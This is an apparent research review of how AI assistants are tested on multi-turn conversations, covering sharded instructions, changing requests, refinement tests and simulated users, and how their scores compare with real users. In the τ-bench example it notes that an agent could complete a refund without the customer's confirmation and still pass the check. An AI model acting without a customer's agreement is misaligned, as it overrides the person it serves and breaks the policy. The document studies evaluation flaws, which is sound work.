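An earlier OpenAI post, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. People were therefore still taking further turns in most of the long tasks that succeeded. OpenAI's researchers are unusually skilled users, so other people may need to intervene more often.

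### Who writes the brief?

The main objection to testing with one complete request is that users seldom write one. Experts who had already done similar work wrote GDPval's requests, which then went through several rounds of review. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who completed the project also supplied the brief, and the researchers went back to ask for clarifications and missing files. Before the model starts, someone else has already decided what the client wants and which materials matter.

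Those decisions are a large part of what people contribute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that people using Claude Code typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also does more work per instruction for people who know the subject better. A complete brief in effect gives every model the kind of instructions an expert would write.

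Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also lose accuracy when a tester reveals the same information over several turns instead of in one prompt.

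Defenders reply that better models need fewer instructions because they can infer more. An agent stronger than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, could open all the files and find the right column without directions. Users can also write down their standing requirements once. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use *skills*, which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. A short message such as "do the monthly report" may then be a complete request, because the other requirements are already written down.

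This reply is convincing for information that the agent can find or reasonably guess, but not for facts like the museum's pension contributions if only the finance officer has the figure. A good assistant might ask for it, but then the test needs a second turn.

A test can also leave out some of the context and still send only one request. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, evaluates models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models must gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored an average of 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including those two, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

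### Evidence that would settle it

A direct test of the defenders' reply would use jobs that people have already done with an assistant. Each model would get the person's real opening message in one run and a complete brief in another, and the same graders would score both. If the gap between the two scores shrinks with each generation of models, the defenders are right about those jobs. The testers should record whether each fact missing from the opening message was in the files, was a common professional convention or was known only to a person. Better models should close the part of the gap that comes from files and conventions. If a large gap remains because of facts that only people know, tests with complete requests will continue to overstate what users get.

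Records of delegated work could also help. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, suggests that engineering teams measure how often someone has to step in to redirect an agent. Teams would need to compare similar tasks over time and record the reason for each intervention. People will step in less often to correct mistakes as models improve, but they will still need another turn when they learn something new or change their minds. The SWE-chat logs partly support the defenders, since few users changed their goal partway through. But some users whose goals stayed the same may have been correcting the agent over requirements they had never stated.

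Whether complete requests are good enough for a test also depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. If models rank in the same order on short requests as on complete ones, complete requests are good enough for that choice, even if every score is too high. Someone who wants to know how much of a freelancer's work an agent can take over needs an accurate percentage, and the Remote Labor Index excludes any project that required talking to the client.

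## The case for spreading a known task over several turns

A tester can take a task from a single-turn benchmark, divide it among several messages, send them one at a time and check the final answer with the original verifier. Both versions contain the same task, so a lower score on the divided version can't come from the task being harder. Advocates see this as a way to test how assistants handle incomplete requests while keeping automatic scoring.

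### Turns that depend on each other

MT-Bench, released in 2023, was an early and widely used multi-turn test. Testers ask the model a question, then make a second request on the same subject, and an LLM judge grades the replies. Laban and colleagues object that in tests of this kind, which they call *episodic*, a grader can score each turn separately. If someone asks for a summary of an article and then for a poem on the same topic, the poem doesn't affect whether the summary was right. In the museum session, by contrast, the message about the grant changed what a correct memo would contain.

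Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) add in *TURNWISE* that a poor MT-Bench score may only mean that the model is weak in general, because MT-Bench has no single-turn versions of its tasks for comparison.

Laban and colleagues avoid both problems with *sharding*, which turns one complete instruction into a set of short messages, or *shards*, that together contain the same information. A language model splits the instruction into single facts and rewrites each as something a user might type. The opening shard gives the general goal, and the others can follow in any order. The researchers discarded an instruction if models given all its shards at once scored less than 80% of their original result, since the rewriting had probably lost information. They reviewed the rest by hand and kept 600 instructions. These cover six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software,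 school arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents.

A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. Laban and colleagues use this simulated user to study the assistant's behaviour and do not present it as a realistic person. Another component sorts each of the assistant's replies into categories such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempted answer, and passes attempted answers to the verifier. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. This rule favours the assistant on sharded tasks, because it may get several tries at them but only one at the complete version.

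### One problem in five forms

The experiment uses five types of conversation. The scores below are averages over the four tasks with pass-or-fail answers (code, database queries, software commands and arithmetic).

| Type | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the shards in one message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
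| Sharded | One shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | One shard per message, then a last message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, together with all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The concatenated type shows whether a lower score comes from rewriting the task or from spreading it over several turns. If the rewriting had made the tasks harder, models would also do badly on the list of shards.

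Jay's snowball problem shows how a model can go wrong in the sharded type. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours instead of the correct five.

The model has to abandon that answer and start again. If it tries to adjust the answer, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, that Jay needs another 1.2 hours at 20 an hour to replace them, and that the total is 4.2 hours. This is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours. A model that gets the concatenated message has no earlier answer to adjust.

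### How large the loss is

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest, on the full, concatenated and sharded versions of each task. With ten runs per instruction, the experiment took more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. Every model did worse on the sharded version of every task than on the full version. Scores on the concatenated version averaged 95.1% of those on the full version, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

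The paper's best-known figure, an average drop of 39%, comes from dividing each model's sharded score on each task by its full score. GPT-4.1, for example, kept 75% of its full score on code (72.6 against 96.6) and 50% on summaries (13.3 against 26.5). Averaging these ratios over the six tasks and then over the 15 models gives 61%, a loss of 39%. GPT-4.1's 13-point loss on summaries therefore lowers the average more than its 24-point loss on code.

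The introduction also gives a drop of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%. The 90% can't be an average over all six tasks, because no model scored above 55 on captions or above 32 on summaries, even with the full instruction. Laban and colleagues do not specify which results they averaged, so readers can check only the 39% against the published scores.

An average also hides whether a model has become worse at a task or merely less consistent. Laban and colleagues therefore calculate three measures from the scores S₁ to S_N that a model gets in N runs of the same instruction:

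> average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) ÷ N
>
> aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
>
> unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

They illustrate the difference with ten instructions and an average score of 60%. A model that always solves six and never solves the other four has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90.

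When models received instructions in shards over several turns instead of all at once, their aptitude fell by an average of 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same sharded instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models lost reliability much more than ability.

On pass-or-fail tasks, however, the formulas tend to classify losses as unreliability. If a model solves a problem in ten runs out of ten from the full instruction, but in only three out of ten when the instruction is split into shards over several turns, its 90th percentile score is 100 in both cases, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. Yet a user who has the conversation once will probably see the model fail a problem it solved every time from the full instruction.

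Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, did little to make GPT-4o more reliable on sharded instructions. Its unreliability stayed near 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. On full instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. Even at 0, small numerical differences inside the computer can change a word, and a different word in an early reply can alter everything that follows.

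Another objection is that nobody reveals a request one fact at a time. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions and split each into anywhere from two to eight messages. Both models they tried, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, became much less reliable with just two messages, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

Laban and colleagues also found a task where splitting the input over several turns did no harm. When GPT-4o translated a German document into English, it scored 40.9 if it received two sentences at a time and 35.9 if it received the whole document at once. The model could translate each pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones. They expect a loss only when a task has several requirements and a new one can change the whole answer.

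### Building a conversation backwards

In sharding, the user only adds information. Tack and colleagues extended the method so that the user can also revise a detail or switch to another task, as the museum manager did.

But a benchmark has an answer only for its own problem, not for every stage of a longer conversation. Tack and colleagues therefore make the original problem the final state of the conversation and invent a history that leads up to it. GPT-5.1 first extracts the job and its details from the problem. To create a revision, it makes up a wrong value for one detail, which the user later corrects. To create a switch, it makes up a related task for the user to ask about earlier. A solver then checks that the details invented for the earlier task do not change the answer to the original one. By the last turn, the job and details match the source problem and the user has disclosed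 all of them, so the original verifier can score the result.

For Jay's problem, the method might produce a user who first asks how many snowballs Jay can make in two hours at 15 an hour. The user then corrects the rate to 20 and asks how long Jay needs to reach 60. Once the user mentions the melting, the answer is five hours, as in the original problem.

Most of the user's messages come from a template, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Every model therefore gets the same words, as it would with a single complete request, but a model that asks a sensible question gets no proper answer.

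Tack and colleagues converted four benchmarks into conversations of up to seven turns, each with two reveals, two revisions and two switches. They tested nine models from late 2025 and 2026. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single request and from the changing conversation.

| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Document search (BrowseComp+) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
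|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Oddly, the strongest models' scores fell more on school arithmetic than on repairing real software. The software set has only 50 tasks, so Gemini's drop from 86% to 84% amounts to one task. A coding agent can also reread the project's files at any point, whereas the facts of an arithmetic problem are only in the conversation.

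Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero on software repair. These zeros do not mean that the models misunderstood every request, because Tack and colleagues report that several agents, such as GPT-5.1, used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per turn. Those agents spent nearly all their calls looking through files and fewer than 4 in 100 editing or running code. The researchers raised the allowance to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit the limit more readily. DeepSeek therefore had twice GPT-5.1's allowance when it scored its unchanged 76%, and the software column is a poor guide to which model best follows a changing request.

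The arithmetic results are easier to interpret because they involve no tools. GPT-5.5 lost 3 points with two reveals alone, 2 with two revisions and 11.5 with two switches. GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on problems from the same benchmark when Laban and colleagues sharded them. Those conversations had more steps, but the number of steps is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since two messages were enough to lower GPT-4o's performance. Newer models are probably much better at arithmetic that arrives in pieces.

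The same is not true of document search, where reveals alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%, a larger drop than when all three kinds of change occurred together. With 100 tasks, some of that is chance.

Tack and colleagues also tested whether a conversation's length alone lowers accuracy. GPT-5.1 solved 87.0% of the arithmetic problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. When the user repeated earlier messages to bring the total to seven turns, it solved 87.5%. When the three added turns contained further changes instead, it solved 82.0%. Because the repeated messages restated earlier content, they may have offset some of the harm from the extra length.

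### Why scores fall

Laban and colleagues looked for model behaviors associated with failure in their conversations. On code and arithmetic, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Models also kept adding to their earlier attempts, and even their correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the longest replies scored lowest. In the summary task, where each message supplied two more documents, models cited documents from the middle of the conversation less often. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations were to documents from the latest message and 8% were to documents from the second.

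All this fits the idea that models guess at missing facts and then treat the guesses as settled. But these are correlations, and a model may write a long reply because the run is already going badly.

The recap conversations give better evidence. Each ends with a message that contains everything in the concatenated version, so the main difference is the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 59.1 on the sharded version, 76.6 with the recap, and 90.9 on the concatenated version. Repeating the facts at the end therefore recovered 17.5 points, leaving a gap of about 14. This suggests that roughly half the loss comes from scattering the facts and half from keeping the earlier conversation in view. Laban and colleagues accordingly advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect their requirements into one message and start again.

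*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* examines the effect of earlier replies more directly. The researchers replayed sharded conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing all the earlier replies has mixed effects because they may contain bad guesses, but also useful work or a question needed to understand the user's next message.

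The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the full version and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the result, although most edits changed nothing. That percentage makes the method look better than it is, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and many had already failed outright and could not get worse. In a check with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, the edits did help more than rerunning the conversation.

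The small average gain from blanking is hard to reconcile with the 14 points GPT-4o lost because of the earlier exchange. The models and scoring differ, but the two causes may also interact. While the facts are still scattered, a model may fail even with its old replies blanked. Once the facts are in one place, an old wrong answer may be the only thing left to mislead it. An experiment that gathered the facts and blanked the replies, separately and together, on the same current models would test this.

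Some of the loss comes from software around the model. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) sharded 750 questions that each require combining several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. They gave them to ten models, with seven systems that search a set of documents before each reply. With the same models, the average loss from sharding was 11.7% when the system searched using everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it searched using only the latest message.

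Handa and Azad trace the loss to two failures. Sometimes the rewording alone led the search system to worse documents, before any conversation had taken place. In other cases the system found the right documents during the conversation, but the model failed to combine them. Without any search, scores fell by 17%, but they were low to begin with, so the drop was only four points, from 23 to 19.

A model may also lose track of the user's goal, or identify it correctly and still get the answer wrong. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn to state the user's current goal. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals, but 82% of the time in those with two switches. They then added an accurate statement of the current goal and facts to each later message in GPT-5.5's database conversations. With two switches, accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% the model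 reached from a single request. Losing track thus explains much of the drop in accuracy in these conversations, but not all.

More thinking time does not seem to help. GPT-5.1 solved 83% of the changing arithmetic problems without its reasoning mode and 82% with it, and Laban and colleagues had found equally large losses in the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Training did help the small model Qwen3-4B. After fewer than 50 steps on converted arithmetic problems, its score on changing conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and it got no worse at single requests. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from a lack of practice, since developers have trained models largely on requests that do not change.

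### Conversations that cost little

Graf and colleagues built a test, TurnWise, in which the final request is complete by itself. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark, and added related exchanges before them to make conversations of up to eight user turns. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, then asks the model to describe a winning play as a commentator would. An older model, GPT-4, wrote all the earlier replies, so every model tested continues the same conversation.

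An LLM judge compares the model's final reply with GPT-4's answer to the same request sent alone. The model's win rate can then be compared with its ordinary AlpacaEval score. Across ten models, the difference ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 7.7, with six models changing by less than 2 points. GPT-5.2 lost about one point and GPT-5 Chat lost five.

The results were less reassuring when the judge compared each model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the single request. For nine of the ten models, it preferred the single-turn reply more often. GPT-5.2's conversational replies won 47.6% of the time and GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2%.

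Both results can be true, because a strong model can write a slightly worse reply and still beat GPT-4. The decline hardly shows until the model is compared with itself. Length may also contribute. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and Graf and colleagues correct for length in the comparison with GPT-4 but not in their main measure for the self-comparison. There, a model that matched the brief style of the earlier replies would lose because of length alone.

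TurnWise removes most of what caused trouble in the sharded conversations. The last message is complete, the user takes nothing back, and the model has made no earlier mistakes. The losses are mostly small, as Laban and colleagues would therefore predict from their translation test. They also suggest that a few thousand words of related conversation do little harm by themselves.

### When another turn helps

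People often send a follow-up message because the first answer was not good enough. In that case, it is natural to compare the revised answer with the first. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems from fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if an LLM judge ticks every item. The model can revise its answer up to four times.

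Revising without guidance barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and many models got slightly worse. When the user's next message listed the checklist items the answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, and nine of the eleven commercial reasoning models finished above 90%.

The guidance in this test comes straight from the marking scheme. The results show that models can make precise corrections, but few users could list everything that is wrong. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half the items, the models fixed the problems mentioned in the message and mostly failed to find the others. In the museum, the assistant could correct the salary line once it had the pension figure, but another request to improve the memo would not have led it to the mistake.

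In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested four models over 12 turns on 50 tasks each in mathematics, coding and scientific ideas. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, averaged over several kinds of follow-up message. Asking it to explain each step in more detail worked best, raising its score to 76%. On code, the better models did best on the first turn, and their scores often fell to nearly zero by the fourth.

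We can infer little about conversations from the coding result, because from the second turn onward the model saw only its own previous answer and an instruction such as "refine it", without the original task. A programmer who had to keep improving code without knowing what it was for would also break it before long. A mathematical solution usually contains enough of the problem for the model to continue, which may be why the mathematics results did not worsen in the same way.

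The mathematics gains also need some caution. When asked for more detail, Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, ended at 82%, ahead of Claude. A Gemini model with access to the correct solution graded these answers, and the result is surprising enough that grading errors are a real possibility.

### How far the designs disagree

The sharding and RefineBench results can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. Later messages hurt in the sharding study, where Laban and colleagues compare a conversation with a single request that contains all the information. They help in RefineBench, where Lee and colleagues compare the end of a conversation with its first answer, which the model wrote without seeing the checklist. A sharded conversation also improves after its first message, because the opening question alone doesn't contain enough information to work out when Jay will be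 ready. To make the two results comparable, a tester would have to put the RefineBench checklist in the first message and see whether models then did better than they do after four corrections.

There is still disagreement about how much harm comes from merely revealing a request bit by bit. For GPT-5.5, the drop in performance is now small on arithmetic but still large on document search. The five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* also did worse on sharded tasks, by amounts that depended on both the task and the model. The 39% figure describes models from early 2025 on one mixture of tasks, so it would be a mistake to apply it to current assistants or to treat it as the share of their usefulness that people lose in conversation.

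The method is more useful for comparing models. Scores from complete requests can be too high and still be useful if they rank the models correctly, as they sometimes do. In Handa and Azad's experiment, the search system that lost the most points still finished first because it had started so far ahead. But on the database queries that Tack and colleagues converted, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third place among nine models to last, so a company that chose it from the single-turn scores would have chosen badly for users who change their minds. With 100 queries, a gap of a few points between two models could be chance, but DeepSeek's drop of 23 points is too large for that.

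Every converted task is still a problem that somebody had already solved. The user's wishes may change along the way, but only as planned in advance, and nothing the assistant writes can give the user a new idea.

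## The case for simulated users, and how far they resemble people

A simulated user adapts the conversation to each model's replies, which recorded messages and tasks split up in advance cannot do.

Simulated users are also cheap. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for each conversation in which a person worked through a maths problem with an assistant, and 9 cents when a simulated user did the same. At 9 cents each, 10,000 conversations cost about $900, and a tester can run them all again when a new model comes out.

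### One τ-bench task from start to finish

Much of the research on simulated users builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents in an invented online shop (115 tasks) and an invented airline (50 tasks). In one of the shop tasks, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions are to mention the return and the exchange together. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

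The agent never sees these instructions. It has a policy document and 15 tools for looking up customers, orders and products, changing orders, doing arithmetic and transferring the customer to a human. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both.

In an invented conversation, Mei asks for both the return and the exchange. The agent asks who she is, finds her account from her name and postcode, reads the order and looks up cheaper beds and chairs. It explains that it can do only one, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, calls the return tool and tells her it is done, and the simulator ends the conversation with a stop signal. Throughout, the simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

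A program then compares the shop's database with the correct final version, in which the only change is that the bottle has been returned and refunded to a particular credit card. The agent passes only if the database matches and its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returned the bottle without waiting for Mei's agreement would also pass, although this breaks the policy.

This check works only if each task has one correct ending, so Yao and colleagues ran the tasks repeatedly, read the conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. This is why Mei's instructions specify in advance what she will do if she can't have both. A real customer might hear the two figures and decide she would rather have the chair. The simulated user can react to the agent, but its preferences are as fixed as those in a task split over several turns.

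Because the simulator phrases things differently each time, an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If it succeeded in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for one task is

> pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successful runs) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n runs)

An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of about 54%, because both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, had a pass^1 of 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 below 25%.

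### What later tests add

In τ-bench only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a set of phone-support tasks in which the simulated user has a mock phone and 30 tools for checking and changing its settings. The agent has to tell the user what to do, such as turn off airplane mode. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini than when the agent operated the phone itself.

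The phone also constrains the simulator, since the simulated user can read the signal strength from it instead of making it up. Annotators found simulator errors in 16% of the phone conversations, compared with 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones. The error made the task impossible to complete in 12% of the shop conversations and 13% of the airline ones, so even a perfect agent could not have scored much above 87% with that simulator.

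Each of the 2,620 problems in *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) opens with a vague request from a simulated user, such as when the "big game" is. The simulator withholds the details (here the NBA, the Los Angeles Lakers and October) until the agent asks for them. After the agent answers, the simulator generates a follow-up question that builds on the answer, and later a second. The best of nine agents, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of conversations.

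All nine agents did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because the LLM judge is given only the tool results for the current request and can penalize an agent for reusing something it found earlier. A checking step also flagged 43% of a sample of 1,272 simulator messages for faults such as repetition or ignoring what the agent had said. Rewriting the flagged messages reduced the number of faults found by an automatic count, but only from 335 to 197.

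TurnFlow, by Chen and colleagues, leaves fewer decisions to the simulator. A language model reads the assistant's reply and notes what the assistant asked, settled or missed. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant or adding a constraint, and a language model writes the message. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory list in Excel grows message by message until it includes barcode scanning, live updates between several sites and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a schedule to build it all in a couple of months. To pass, the assistant has to say that this has become a much larger project.

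Nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the 490 scenarios. All of them passed at least 87% of the scenarios that mainly require keeping track of details. They averaged only about 25% both when the job had outgrown its limits and when the user had moved on to the details of a plan that no longer made sense. On the 200 matched cases from the replay experiment, the pass rate was seven points lower with the reactive user than with templates that supplied the same facts on a fixed schedule.

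### People in the simulated user's place

All these tests assume that a simulated user makes about the same demands on an agent as a person would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this by giving τ-bench's user instructions to 451 people in the United States. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, chatting with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

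In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and explained that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

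Zhou and colleagues compare such behaviour along four dimensions:

- *Communication style* covers the length, politeness and punctuation of messages.
- *Information pattern* is how much the user reveals at a time, and how early.
- *Clarification* covers expressions of doubt or certainty and questions back to the agent.
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each dimension contains several measures, such as the percentage of messages with a polite word. For each measure, Zhou and colleagues calculate a Dice score from the simulator's value M and the human value H:

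> Dice = 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

Polite words appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, which gives 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Identical values would give 100. Each dimension's score, D1 to D4, is the average over its measures.

The *User-Sim Index* combines these four scores with two others:

> User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) ÷ 6

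The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, find the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average the differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. Eval measures how closely a simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

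DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, the average of 45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3. Comparing the three groups of people with one another gives an index of 92.7.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
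| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between DeepSeek and people, but some style measures, such as the use of dashes, can hardly affect how an agent looks up an order. On a subset of 50 tasks, dashes appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages and 1.7% of people's. The simulators come much closer to people in the row for task outcomes, which is the relevant one for someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds.

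Even there, most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated users who volunteer information and keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary these habits one at a time to see which raises the success rate.

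Instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and pushing back, made its messages less polite and less front-loaded, as intended. But it also expressed too much uncertainty and used even more dashes, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Choosing a stronger model doesn't reliably help either. GPT-4o mini had an index of 72.1, compared with 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

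Simulated users were also too generous when they rated the agent. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. Human participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. They could not see the database, so some may have believed an agent that had made the wrong change.

The participants were role-playing and had no money or air purifier at stake. GPT-5 also screened their conversations and removed those it classified as careless or out of character. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Real customers are probably more varied than the people in this comparison.

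### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, began by testing whether it matters which model plays the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two laboratories test their agents with different simulators, a lead of nearly nine points may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

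To compare simulated users with people, the study first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. It then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, for a total of 18. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of them. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs.

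The American participants were either white people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

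The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because every participant in one group was white and every participant in the other was Black, the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. With the simulated user, the average success rate on the 18 tasks was 50.0%, almost the same as for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points higher than for the other group. A company that relied on the simulated user would not learn that its agent served some customers worse than others.

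### Why one study finds inflation and the other finds errors both ways

Zhou and colleagues report that simulated users mostly produce success rates that are too high. Seshadri and colleagues report that the rates are too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks.

The hardest tasks were those on which the agent failed all five simulated runs. Its simulated success rate on them is zero, so a single success with a person makes the simulation appear to underestimate the agent. On the easiest tasks, where the simulated rate is 100%, any failure with a person makes the simulation appear to overestimate it. Luck adds to the effect because each task had only five runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five, which would put the task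 in the hardest group. With only three tasks per level, one such task can change a level's result considerably.

Over all 18 tasks the two studies agree better. The success rate was 50.0% with the simulated user and 45.2% with the American participants, so here too simulation overstated success, by about five points. This figure is rough, because the 50.0% comes from the same runs that Seshadri and colleagues used to choose equal numbers of tasks at each level, and new runs might give a different average. The studies also used different agents, and Zhou and colleagues included airline tasks.

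Calibration error is never quite zero, even between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues measured 8.1 points between human groups and 9.6 points for GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues report an error of 15.1 points without a human baseline, and some of that error is probably ordinary variation between people and between runs.

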